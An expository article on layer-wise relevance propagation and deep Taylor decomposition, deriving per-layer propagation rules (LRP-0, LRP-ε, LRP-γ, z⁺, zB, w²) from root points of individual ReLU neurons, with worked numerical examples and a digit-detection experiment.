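# Deep Taylor decomposition and the choice of propagation rules by layer

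## Relevance propagation and the limits of a single Taylor expansion

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining individual outputs of a neural network. Given an input, such as a photograph, and an output, such as the network's score for the class "rooster", LRP assigns each input variable a relevance, which is the share of the score that the variable accounts for. For images, the result is a heatmap with one value per pixel. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and later work applied it to text, brain recordings and microscope slides. LRP needs only a trained network and does not require pixel-level labels.

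The computation runs backwards through the network, one layer at a time. At each layer, a formula called the propagation rule divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it. Practitioners commonly use different rules at different depths of the same network. LRP's developers proposed the theory of deep Taylor decomposition to justify such choices. It builds on the Taylor expansion, a standard way to approximate a complicated function by a simple one, and on the finding that the expansion gives poor explanations when applied to a whole deep network at once.

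### The backward pass

The theory mostly concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A neuron $k$ in such a network computes

$$a_k = \max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big),$$

where the $a_j$ are the activations of the layer below, $w_{jk}$ is the weight on the connection from neuron $j$, and $b_k$ is a bias. When the weighted sum is positive the neuron outputs it unchanged; otherwise it outputs zero.

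An explanation starts with an ordinary forward pass, which fixes all the activations. LRP then sets the relevance of the chosen output neuron to its score $f(x)$, normally the value before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. From there each neuron $k$ passes a message $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ down its connection to each neuron $j$, subject to two constraints:

$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}.$$

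A neuron hands on all the relevance it has, and its own relevance is the sum of the messages from above. It follows that the total stays the same from layer to layer:

$$\sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k = \dots = f(x).$$

This property is called conservation. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares it to Kirchhoff's law for electrical circuits, under which the current entering a node equals the current leaving it.

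Most rules fit one general formula,

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}} R_k,$$

in which $z_{jk}$ stands for the extent to which neuron $j$ helped to make neuron $k$ relevant. Choosing a propagation rule means choosing $z_{jk}$. The simplest choice is $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$, the actual contribution of neuron $j$ in the forward pass, and the resulting rule goes by the name LRP-0.

LRP-0 can produce very large messages when the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron without bias has relevance 2 and two inputs, which contribute 3 and −1 to its sum. LRP-0 sends messages of 3 and −1, so the input with the negative contribution gets negative relevance. If the contributions are instead 3 and −2.9, the sum shrinks to 0.1, and the same relevance of 2 splits into messages of 60 and −58. Relevance is still conserved, since the messages sum to 2. Bach and colleagues noted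 that messages can grow without bound and proposed adding a small stabilising term $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, though this term absorbs some relevance.

Biases also disturb conservation, so it is only approximate in most real networks. If the denominator is the full sum $z_k$, including the bias $b_k$, the messages leaving neuron $k$ add up to $R_k(1 - b_k/z_k)$. For an active neuron, a positive bias absorbs relevance and a negative bias creates it.

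### What the constraints leave open

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by its constraints and not by an algorithm, so any procedure that satisfies them counts. They also gave an example of how little this settles. Take a linear classifier $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ and give each input the relevance

$$R_i = f(x)\,\frac{|w_i x_i|}{\sum_{i'} |w_{i'} x_{i'}|}.$$

The relevances add up to $f(x)$. But they all have the sign of $f(x)$, so if the classifier detects a cat, every pixel counts as evidence for the cat, including those that lowered the score. Bach and colleagues considered this unrealistic for many problems, and preferred to give each input its own term $w_i x_i$ plus an equal share of the bias.

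*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) turned the requirements into formal definitions. It considers a function $f$ that is never negative and measures how much of some object an image contains. A heatmap method is *conservative* if the pixel relevances sum to $f(x)$ for every image $x$. It is *positive* if no pixel ever has negative relevance. It is *consistent* if it is both. When the network detects nothing and $f(x) = 0$, a consistent method must therefore produce a blank heatmap, rather than one with positive and negative patches that cancel.

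Positivity assumes that nothing in the image is evidence against the object. The formula that Bach and colleagues had called unrealistic passes the test of consistency because it is conservative and positive for a non-negative $f$.

Montavon and colleagues describe two cruder methods that are consistent but explain nothing. One spreads the score evenly, so that each of the $d$ pixels gets $f(x)/d$ whatever the image shows. The other gives the whole score to the first pixel. They conclude that nobody can write down in advance every property a meaningful heatmap should have. The meaning has to come from the procedure that generates the heatmap, and the definitions serve as a check on it.

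The first propagation rules were chosen largely by trial and error. Montavon and colleagues described the choice as "mainly heuristic", and published advice supports this description. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* reports that a rule giving negative contributions some weight worked well on CaffeNet, an image classifier, while a rule counting only positive contributions was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. A third rule, with a stabiliser, had done well on text. If the usual rules work poorly, the tutorial suggests trying a larger set and choosing the rule for each layer by pixel-flipping, a test that removes the most relevant pixels first and tracks how fast the score falls. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, state that no single rule works equally well for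 all models and datasets.

It then became common to use different rules at different layers. The medical imaging paper *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for instance, applies the stabilised rule in the fully connected classification layer and a rule that separates positive from negative contributions in the convolutional layers below it. Users of LRP therefore have to decide which rule to use at each layer, and they need a basis for that choice other than whether the heatmaps look right.

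### Expanding a function around a root point

A Taylor expansion suggests a more principled answer, because it splits a function value into parts that belong to individual inputs. Around a reference input $\tilde{x}$, it reads

$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

Each first-order term involves a single input and becomes that input's relevance $R_i$. The higher-order terms mostly involve several inputs, and the method drops them. If $\tilde{x}$ is a root point, so that $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, the constant term is zero. The relevances then sum to $f(x)$ minus the dropped terms.

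An input gets a high relevance score if it differs from its value at the root point $\tilde{x}$ and the function is sensitive to it there. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical building detector. For a photograph of a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with only the building blurred out. The difference $x - \tilde{x}$ then contains only the building, so the trees and sky receive no relevance.

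The derivative at $x$ describes how the score would change with the input, not what the score consists of. In an image of a scooter, Samek and colleagues found that the derivative was large over stretches of empty street. They interpreted this to mean that placing something resembling a motorbike there would have raised the score.

The expansion is exact for a linear model. For $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the origin is a root point, there are no higher-order terms, and $R_i = w_i x_i$, which is the intuitive answer. The choice of root still matters. Take $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ at the point $(1, 3)$, where $f = 5$. Expanding at the origin gives relevances of 2 and 3. Expanding at $(-1, 2)$, the root nearest to $(1, 3)$, gives 4 and 1. Both explanations are consistent and neither has a remainder, yet they disagree about which input matters more because they compare the input with different reference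 points. The origin represents the absence of both inputs, while the nearest root represents the smallest change that would bring the score to zero.

*Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues) uses the product $f(x, y) = xy$ to illustrate the opposite extreme. At the origin both derivatives are zero, so both relevances are zero and the entire value is in the second-order term. The inputs matter only jointly, which a sum of separate contributions cannot represent. Moving the root point does not help much. The expansion at $(0, y)$ assigns all of $xy$ to the first input, while the expansion at $(x, 0)$ assigns it all to the second. Always taking the nearest root makes the explanation flip, with the full value of 2 going to the first input at $(1, 2)$ and to the second at $(2, 1)$.

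### A whole network in one expansion

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into linear regions, which are connected sets of inputs over which the gradient is constant, so a first-order Taylor expansion is exact within a single region.

If the network also has no biases, even the root point comes free. Multiply the input by a positive number $t$, and every weighted sum in the network grows or shrinks by the same factor without changing sign. The same neurons stay active, and $f(tx) = t f(x)$. The points $tx$ therefore all lie in the linear region of $x$, and as $t$ approaches zero they approach a root. Expanding there gives

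$$R_i = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

an explanation known as gradient×input. It is exactly conservative, and it costs one backward pass. Its weakness is the reference, which is close to a blank input and usually far from the image. According to Samek and colleagues, such a remote point does not put the prediction in context, and the heatmap picks up spurious negative relevance.

A closer root seems the obvious remedy. The nearest one solves

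$$\min_{\xi} \|\xi - x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\xi) = 0,$$

with $\xi$ restricted to valid inputs. For a smooth $f$ and an otherwise unrestricted search, the gradient at the nearest root points the same way as $x - \tilde{x}$, so no relevance is negative. Finding that root is another matter. In a deep network the problem is generally non-convex, and an iterative search can be slow, can stop at a root that is not the nearest, or can find none.

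Even in a network with one hidden layer, a successful search for a root can leave much of the score unexplained. Montavon and colleagues trained such a network to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 placed beside a distractor from 4 to 9. Its output was the sum of the activations of its 400 hidden neurons. They accepted as a root the nearest point where the output fell below a tenth of its original value. The heatmaps were mostly positive and mostly in the right place, but their totals fell well short of the output. Some shortfall is unavoidable here because a hidden neuron that is active at $x$ and inactive at the root contributes to the score but has zero slope at the root, so the explanation omits its contribution.

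With deep classifiers of photographs, a nearby root may also be useless even when the search finds one. Changes too small for a person to see can collapse the classifier's score, and inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) attributes this partly to the number of pixels. An image of 224 by 224 has 50,176 of them, and many negligible effects add up to a large one. An adversarial root satisfies every formal requirement, since it is close to $x$ and has a score of zero. But each relevance contains the factor $x_i - \tilde{x}_i$, so when that difference is imperceptible noise, the heatmap shows the noise.

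Bach and colleagues noticed this difficulty in 2015 and considered searching for a root along the straight line from the image to its closest neighbour of another class. For natural images, that line soon leaves the set of realistic pictures, because a blend of two photographs rarely looks like a real photograph. The resulting root is no longer adversarial, but it is not a meaningful reference either.

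The gradient also becomes less reliable with depth. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons per hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and the gradient at one input gave almost no indication of the gradient at the next. They also proved that, across $L$ layers of a plain network, the correlation between gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$, which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

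This result applies to fully connected networks with random initial weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. The theorem also covers only "typical" pairs of inputs, whose patterns of active neurons overlap no more than expected by chance, so the evidence for close neighbours comes from the experiment. Shattering is much milder in residual networks, in which connections skip over layers. With batch normalisation and suitable rescaling, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues illustrate the effect in a trained network. They fed the image classifier VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changed far more quickly than the score did. This shows that the effect can survive training, though one clip cannot show how common it is.

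Shattering is closely tied to the size of the linear regions. The 2020 review cites a worst-case result that the number of gradient discontinuities in a deep ReLU network can grow exponentially with depth, though networks in use may have fewer. Where regions are small, the gradient at a root describes the function only near that root, and the path from the root to $x$ crosses many boundaries where the slope changes. Bias-free networks avoid this problem only along the ray from the origin through $x$, which stays within one region. That region can be very narrow in other directions, so two almost identical images can still have quite different gradients.

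Samek and colleagues add an objection that would hold even if the search for a root point were perfect. Some neurons in a deep network respond to a handful of inputs and others to nearly all, and the score combines the effects of both. The specialised neurons switch on between a neutral reference and the image, so no single linear function can fit the score both before and after they do, wherever the root point lies.

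Working layer by layer does not automatically remove these problems. The same review proves that, in a ReLU network without biases, applying LRP-0 at every layer gives exactly gradient×input, which is the single expansion near the origin, with all its noise. Any improvement therefore has to come from the choice of rules. Montavon and colleagues proposed deriving those rules from a separate expansion for each neuron. A ReLU neuron has only two linear pieces, separated by a plane defined by its weights and bias, so finding a root point takes a line of algebra instead of a search.

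## How a reference point for one neuron becomes a propagation rule

Deep Taylor decomposition breaks the explanation of a network into many small problems, one per neuron. Suppose the backward pass has reached a layer whose neurons have relevances $R_k$. Each $R_k$ depends on the activations $a_j$ of the layer below, so the total relevance is a sum of functions of those activations. Montavon and colleagues expand each function in the sum separately, around a root point $\tilde{a}^{(k)}$ of its own:

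$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{\partial R_k}{\partial a_j}\Big|_{\tilde{a}^{(k)}} \big(a_j - \tilde{a}^{(k)}_j\big).$$

The term for neuron $k$ is the message $R_{j \leftarrow k}$. Once every lower-layer neuron has its relevance, the same procedure repeats one layer down at a time until it reaches the inputs.

Giving each neuron its own root point avoids the loss of relevance that occurs in a single expansion when neurons switch off at the shared reference input. The reference for a neuron that detects an edge in one corner of the image then does not constrain the reference for a neuron that detects a curve in another corner.

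Checking conservation and positivity one neuron at a time is also enough, because the whole heatmap has both properties if every local expansion does.

Montavon and colleagues describe the approach as divide and conquer, and they argue informally that the small problems should be easier than the large one. In a network that recognises cats, the backward pass through the top layers only has to identify which high-level neurons represent the cat, without considering individual pixels. When it reaches the lower layers, the relevance has already been assigned to neurons that respond to the part of the image containing the cat. The argument assumes that training has organised the hidden layers in this way, which is plausible for image classifiers but not guaranteed.

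### A network with one hidden layer

The derivation of the rules starts from a network small enough to solve exactly. It has inputs $x_i$, a layer of hidden neurons that detect features, and an output that adds up the detections:

$$a_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big), \qquad a_k = \sum_j a_j.$$

Montavon and colleagues require every bias $b_j$ to be zero or negative. A blank input, with all $x_i = 0$, then leaves every hidden neuron inactive and the output at zero, so the network has at least one root.

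The backward pass begins by setting the relevance of the output to its value, so $R_k = \sum_j a_j$. This is a linear function of the hidden activations, with a slope of 1 for each. Its roots are all the points where the activations sum to zero, and with two hidden neurons $(1, -1)$ would be one of them. But a ReLU cannot output $-1$. The only non-negative numbers that sum to zero are zeros, so the root point has to be $\tilde{a} = 0$, and the expansion gives

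$$R_j = 1 \cdot (a_j - 0) = a_j.$$

Each hidden neuron receives relevance equal to its activation. This result requires no choice of root point, because restricting it to possible activations leaves only one option.

The next step goes from the hidden neurons to the inputs. Since $R_j = a_j$, the relevance of a hidden neuron has the same formula as the neuron itself:

$$R_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big).$$

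A root point of this function is an input at which the neuron just switches off, where $\sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j = 0$. This is one equation with as many unknowns as there are inputs, so there are many roots. For an image of 1,568 pixels, they form a hyperplane of 1,567 dimensions. The propagation rules differ in which point on this hyperplane they use.

In a deeper network, a hidden neuron's relevance no longer exactly equals its activation, so the step needs a further assumption. The algebra for a single neuron stays the same.

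### From a direction to a rule

Consider one active neuron $k$ with inputs $a_j$, which may be pixels or activations, weights $w_j$ and bias $b$. Its weighted sum is $z = \sum_j a_j w_j + b$, which is positive, and its relevance is $R_k = z$. To find a root point, pick a direction $v$ and move from $a$ along it to $\tilde{a} = a - t v$, where $t$ is the distance in multiples of $v$. The neuron reaches zero when

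$$\sum_j w_j (a_j - t v_j) + b = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{z}{\sum_j w_j v_j}.$$

While the neuron is active, its slope with respect to input $j$ is $w_j$. The message to input $j$ is this slope times the distance that the input has moved, $w_j (a_j - \tilde{a}_j) = w_j t v_j$. Inserting $t$ gives the general rule:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{w_j v_j}{\sum_{j'} w_{j'} v_{j'}} R_k.$$

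This is the general LRP formula with $z_{jk} = w_{jk} v_j$, so choosing a propagation rule means choosing a direction $v$, whose length cancels. The messages always sum to $R_k$. They are all non-negative if moving to the root lowers only inputs with positive weights and raises only inputs with negative weights. The formula fails when $\sum_j w_{jk} v_j = 0$, because the line is then parallel to the plane of roots and never meets it. An inactive neuron needs no search, since it is already at a root and has no relevance to pass on.

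The root point lies exactly where the ReLU bends, and the slope there jumps from $w_j$ to zero, so the messages are undefined without a convention for which slope to use. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the derivation uses the slope from the active side.

Almost every direction yields a formula, so requiring one rules out very few directions. Montavon and colleagues add a condition that the line or segment from $a$ must stay within the values the inputs can take and must contain a root. The original rules differ because these allowed values differ. Pixels have a lowest and a highest value, ReLU activations have only a lower limit of zero, and some inputs have no limits.

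To make the comparison concrete, let the neuron have inputs $a = (1, 2, 1)$, weights $w = (3, -1, 1)$ and no bias. The inputs contribute 3, −2 and 1, so the output is 2, which is the relevance to divide.

### Inputs without limits

If any real number is a valid input, the natural choice is the root point nearest to $a$. The shortest way to a plane is perpendicular to it, which here means along the weights, so $v = w$. The result is the w²-rule:

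$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{w_j^2}{\sum_{j'} w_{j'}^2} R_k.$$

In the example, the squared weights are 9, 1 and 1, so the inputs receive relevance of 1.64, 0.18 and 0.18. The root point is $(0.45, 2.18, 0.82)$. To reach it, we lower the first and third inputs and raise the second, which has a negative weight. All three changes bring the neuron's output closer to zero, so all three inputs get positive relevance.

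The shares do not depend on the inputs, but the explanation still differs from image to image because the relevance $R_k$ divided at each neuron depends on the image. Montavon and colleagues note that the rule resembles older measures of variable importance, which used absolute weights instead of squared ones.

This makes the rule unsuitable for layers that receive ReLU activations. Suppose the inputs to the same neuron were $(0, 0, 4)$. The third input accounts for the entire output of 4, but the w²-rule assigns 3.27 of it to the first input because that input's weight is large. The corresponding root point sets the first input to −1.09, which a ReLU cannot produce.

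### Inputs that cannot be negative

For activations, the search has to stay among non-negative values. One segment that always does so runs from $a$ to the origin. Its direction is $v = a$, and the general formula becomes LRP-0, which Montavon and colleagues call the z-rule:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_j}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'}} R_k.$$

In the example, the bias is zero and the root point is the origin, so the inputs receive their actual contributions, 3, −2 and 1. The second value is negative because moving to the origin also removes the second input, which raises the weighted sum by 2. Removing the other two inputs lowers the sum by 4, for a net decrease of 2.

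A different segment leaves the inhibiting inputs in place. Starting from $a$, it reduces only the inputs with positive weights and ends where they are all zero. At that end, the weighted sum consists of negative contributions and a bias that is zero or negative, so the neuron is inactive and the segment must contain a root. The direction has $v_j = a_j$ where $w_j > 0$ and $v_j = 0$ elsewhere. With $w_j^+ = \max(0, w_j)$, this gives the z⁺-rule:

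$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_j^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'}^+} R_k.$$

The example neuron has positive contributions of 3 and 1, so the relevance of 2 splits into 1.5 and 0.5, and the second input gets nothing. At the root point $(0.5, 2, 0.5)$, the positive contributions total 2 and balance the unchanged negative contribution of −2. The z⁺-rule therefore measures how much of the positive contributions would have to be removed before the neuron switched off. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* mentions that Zhang and colleagues used the same rule in their excitation backprop method.

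Between the directions of LRP-0 and the z⁺-rule lies a continuous range. Samek and colleagues obtain LRP-γ by moving along

$$v_j = a_j \big(1 + \gamma \cdot 1_{w_j > 0}\big),$$

where $1_{w_j > 0}$ equals 1 for positive weights and 0 otherwise. All inputs shrink towards zero, but those with positive weights shrink faster by a factor of $1 + \gamma$. Substituting this direction gives

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j (w_j + \gamma w_j^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} (w_{j'} + \gamma w_{j'}^+)} R_k.$$

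Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives LRP-0, and letting $\gamma$ grow without limit gives the z⁺-rule. In the example, $\gamma = 1$ gives the direction $(2, 2, 2)$, the root point $(0.33, 1.33, 0.33)$ and the relevances 2, −0.67 and 0.67. Even at $\gamma = 0.25$, the second input receives −1.33, compared with −2 under LRP-0.

Sixt and Landgraf print the direction for this rule differently, as $1 + \gamma \cdot 1_{w_j \geq 0}\, a_j$, without multiplying the first term by the input. In the example, that version would give 1.71, −0.29 and 0.57 at $\gamma = 1$. It is probably a misprint, because at $\gamma = 0$ it would distribute relevance according to weight alone. A footnote in the same paper instead gives the root point for $\gamma = 0$ as a multiple of the input, which agrees with the form that Samek and colleagues use.

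### Inputs with a lowest and a highest value

Pixels need their own rule. They have a lowest value $l_j$ and a highest value $h_j$, with $l_j \leq 0 \leq h_j$. Because of the upper limit, an input with a negative weight can move up to a known maximum, which is not possible for activations.

The segment for pixels ends at the image that suppresses the neuron as much as possible. Every pixel with a positive weight takes its lowest value there, and every pixel with a negative weight takes its highest. With $w_j^- = \min(0, w_j)$, the weighted sum at this point is $\sum_j (l_j w_j^+ + h_j w_j^-) + b$. Each term is zero or negative, so the neuron is inactive and the segment contains a root. The direction is

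$$v_j = a_j - l_j 1_{w_j > 0} - h_j 1_{w_j < 0},$$

and the general formula turns into the zB-rule:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_j - l_j w_j^+ - h_j w_j^-}{\sum_{j'} \big(a_{j'} w_{j'} - l_{j'} w_{j'}^+ - h_{j'} w_{j'}^-\big)} R_k.$$

Montavon and colleagues introduce the extra terms in the denominator to ensure that no pixel gets negative relevance. The stabiliser in LRP-ε looks similar but has a different purpose. The numerator equals $(a_j - l_j) w_j^+ + (a_j - h_j) w_j^-$. The first product is non-negative because a pixel is never below its minimum, and the second is non-negative because both its factors are zero or negative.

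Suppose the three inputs in the example are pixels between −1 and 3. The direction is then $(2, -1, 2)$, the root point is $(0.56, 2.22, 0.56)$, and the relevances are 1.33, 0.22 and 0.44. The second input contributed −2 to the output because it has a negative weight and a positive value, but it now gets positive relevance. This is because its value of 2 is judged relative to its maximum of 3, which would have suppressed the neuron even more.

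### Stopping before the root

LRP-ε fits the same framework, although its reference point is not a root. Samek and colleagues derive it by moving from $a$ towards the origin, as for LRP-0, and stopping at

$$\tilde{a} = \delta a, \qquad \delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{a_k + \varepsilon}.$$

Each input has then moved by $(1 - \delta) a_j$, and $1 - \delta$ equals $a_k / (a_k + \varepsilon)$. The message is therefore

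$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_j}{a_k + \varepsilon} R_k,$$

which is LRP-ε for an active neuron. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, so does $\delta$, and the rule becomes LRP-0. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), a review of explanation methods, gives the same derivation but writes the reference point as the number $\varepsilon / (a_k + \varepsilon)$ alone. The reference has to be a point in the space of activations, so the factor $a$ belongs in the formula.

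With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the example has $\delta = 0.2$. The reference point is $(0.2, 0.4, 0.2)$, and the relevances are 2.4, −1.6 and 0.8. They add up to 1.6 instead of the full output of 2 because the neuron still outputs 0.4 at the reference point. This output is the constant term of the Taylor expansion, which LRP-ε does not pass on. The relevance that the stabiliser absorbs is therefore the neuron's output at the reference point.

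The stabiliser shrinks all of a neuron's messages by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. This factor differs between neurons, which changes the explanation. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and no bias, a neuron with an output of 10 loses about 5 percent of its relevance and one with an output of 0.1 loses 83 percent. Neurons whose contributions nearly cancel tend to have small outputs, so the stabiliser shrinks their messages most. In the earlier example with contributions of 3 and −2.9, the messages shrink from 60 and −58 to 10 and −9.67.

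The table collects the results for the example, in order of the distance between the reference point and $a$.

| Rule | Direction $v_j$ | Reference point | Relevance of the inputs | Distance from $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $a_j$ | (0, 0, 0) | 3, −2, 1 | 2.45 |
| LRP-ε, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $a_j$, stopping early | (0.2, 0.4, 0.2) | 2.4, −1.6, 0.8 | 1.96 |
| LRP-γ, $\gamma = 1$ | $a_j(1 + \gamma \cdot 1_{w_j > 0})$ | (0.33, 1.33, 0.33) | 2, −0.67, 0.67 | 1.15 |
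| z⁺-rule | $a_j 1_{w_j > 0}$ | (0.5, 2, 0.5) | 1.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.71 |
| zB-rule, bounds −1 and 3 | $a_j - l_j 1_{w_j > 0} - h_j 1_{w_j < 0}$ | (0.56, 2.22, 0.56) | 1.33, 0.22, 0.44 | 0.67 |
| w²-rule | $w_j$ | (0.45, 2.18, 0.82) | 1.64, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.60 |

All six rows are exact expansions of the same linear function. The first input has the highest relevance in every row, but the relevance of the second ranges from −2 to 0.22. The pattern in the distances is partly general. The w²-rule has the nearest root by construction. For a neuron without bias, the root points of LRP-γ and the z⁺-rule place each input between its actual value and zero, so they are never further from the actual input than the origin is. Samek and colleagues rely on this distance when they recommend rules for particular layers.

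### Why LRP-αβ does not fit

Bach and colleagues proposed another family of rules, LRP-αβ, which handles positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \Big(\alpha \frac{a_j w_j^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'}^+} - \beta \frac{a_j w_j^-}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'}^-}\Big) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1, \quad \beta \geq 0.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, this is the z⁺-rule. Samek and colleagues list that case as the only one with a derivation from deep Taylor decomposition. They do not explain why, but we can find a reason using the direction formula.

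Let $P$ be the sum of the positive contributions to the neuron and $N$ the size of the sum of the negative ones. A direction that reproduces LRP-αβ does exist. It has $v_j = \alpha a_j / P$ for positive weights and $v_j = \beta a_j / N$ for negative weights. The trouble lies in where it leads. The root point has the coordinates

$$\tilde{a}_j = a_j \Big(1 - \frac{\alpha z}{P}\Big) \ \text{ for } w_j > 0, \qquad \tilde{a}_j = a_j \Big(1 - \frac{\beta z}{N}\Big) \ \text{ for } w_j < 0.$$

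For a neuron without bias, these are non-negative only if $N/P$ is at least $\beta/\alpha$. With the common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, the inhibition must be at least half as strong as the excitation. The example neuron, with $P = 4$ and $N = 2$, just meets this condition. Its root point is the origin, and the rule gives the same result as LRP-0.

If the second weight is weakened from −1 to −0.1, the inhibition falls to 0.2 and the output rises to 3.8. LRP-α2β1 still assigns negative relevance equal in size to the whole output, and only the second input can receive it. That input gets −3.8 although it lowered the output by just 0.2. In Taylor terms, this requires the second input to have a reference value of −36. If the inhibition vanishes, no finite root point produces the required message. No input can then receive the negative relevance, so the positive messages alone add up to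 twice the relevance of the neuron.

The other rules for activations have a root within the permitted values for every active neuron whose bias is zero or negative. LRP-αβ with a positive $\beta$ has such a root only for some neurons and inputs, so the derivation does not support its use as a general rule, although LRP-αβ may still be useful as an explanation method.

### Can the root points be negative?

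Researchers also disagree about whether the root points of the other rules take permitted values. Samek and colleagues state that LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ all correspond to root points with positive components, and conclude that these rules suit layers that receive ReLU activations. Sixt and Landgraf object that the root points of LRP-γ can be negative, for example when $\gamma = 0$. Which claim holds depends on the bias.

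For LRP-γ, the root point can be written in terms of $P$, $N$ and $b$:

$$\tilde{a}_j = a_j \frac{\gamma N - (1 + \gamma) b}{(1 + \gamma) P - N} \ \text{ for } w_j > 0, \qquad \tilde{a}_j = a_j \frac{\gamma P - b}{(1 + \gamma) P - N} \ \text{ for } w_j < 0.$$

Suppose the bias is zero or negative. An active neuron must then have more excitation than inhibition, so the denominator is positive. Neither numerator can be negative, because $\gamma$, $P$, $N$ and $-b$ are all at least zero. The root points are therefore non-negative. Calling them "positive" is slightly too strong, because every coordinate is zero for LRP-0 without a bias.

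If the example neuron has a bias of $+1$, its output is 3, and removing all three inputs no longer switches it off. The root point for LRP-0 then lies past the origin, at $(-0.5, -1, -0.5)$. The first formula gives the largest bias that keeps the root point within the permitted range for each version of the rule. With $\gamma = 0$, any positive bias puts it out of range. With $\gamma = 1$, the limit in this example is 1, where the root point is $(0, 1, 0)$. For the z⁺-rule, the limit is 2, the full size of the inhibition.

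Samek and colleagues keep the reference point non-negative by expanding LRP-0 near the origin whatever the bias is, and they include the bias in the denominator. With a bias of $+1$, the origin is a valid activation pattern but not a root, since the neuron still outputs 1 there. The inputs receive 3, −2 and 1, and the remaining 1 stays with the bias. Expanding at the true root instead conserves all the relevance, with messages of 4.5, −3 and 1.5, but that root contains activations that cannot occur.

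Negative biases cause a different problem at the origin, which Sixt and Landgraf illustrate with a layer whose biases are all −1. The origin is a root because the output there is zero, but the neurons are inactive and their slopes are also zero, so an expansion at the origin would give every input a relevance of zero. The requirement of zero or negative biases still guarantees a root between $a$ and the origin, and the usable one is the point where the neuron switches off. For the example neuron with a bias of −1, this point is $(0.5, 1, 0.5)$, and LRP-0 divides the output of 1 into 1.5, −1 and 0.5.

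*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* therefore recommends forcing biases to be zero or negative during training. The tutorial adds that negative biases make activations sparser, which helps separate the relevance of different neurons.

Most published networks were trained without this restriction. For such networks, Montavon and colleagues treat a positive bias as an additional neuron that can receive relevance. The z⁺-rule then has a root with non-negative coordinates again, because the search can reduce the bias along with the other inputs. For the example neuron with a bias of $+1$, the three inputs get 1.8, 0 and 0.6, and the bias gets the remaining 0.6. But the bias is fixed in the actual network, so no input could produce this reference state.

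### The rules on handwritten digits

Montavon and colleagues tested the w²-rule and the zB-rule on the detector described earlier, which detects a target digit beside a distractor. It has exactly the structure of the network with one hidden layer. Its input images measure 28 by 56 pixels, with values from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white. The researchers kept all biases at or below zero throughout the 300,000 training steps.

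They also trained the network to output 100 when a target digit was present and 0 when it was not, instead of a class probability, so every image with a target digit should have roughly the same total relevance to distribute, and the other images should have almost none.

The comparison included the nearest-root expansion of the whole network and sensitivity analysis, which scores each pixel by the squared derivative of the output. For each method, the researchers checked conservation by plotting each image's total relevance against the network's output, and they counted how often pixels received positive and negative values.

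Both deep Taylor rules are conservative and positive, so they avoid the shortfall of the nearest-root expansion. Sensitivity analysis is also positive because its scores are squares, but they do not add up to the output, and only their relative sizes are meaningful.

Montavon and colleagues prove that both deep Taylor rules are consistent for every network of this type, so the plots mainly show that the code matches the formulas. A uniform heatmap would also have passed both checks.

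The location of the relevance is more informative. All four methods put most of it on the digit to be detected and little on the distractor. Sensitivity analysis also highlighted the empty border of the image and concentrated on a few pixels within the digit. The w²-rule produced blurred heatmaps that did not quite line up with the strokes, as expected from a rule that ignores pixel values when it divides a neuron's relevance. The zB-rule's heatmaps were also blurred, but they covered the whole digit and followed its shape. Montavon and colleagues based these judgements on a small number of displayed images and did not measure how much relevance fell on each digit.

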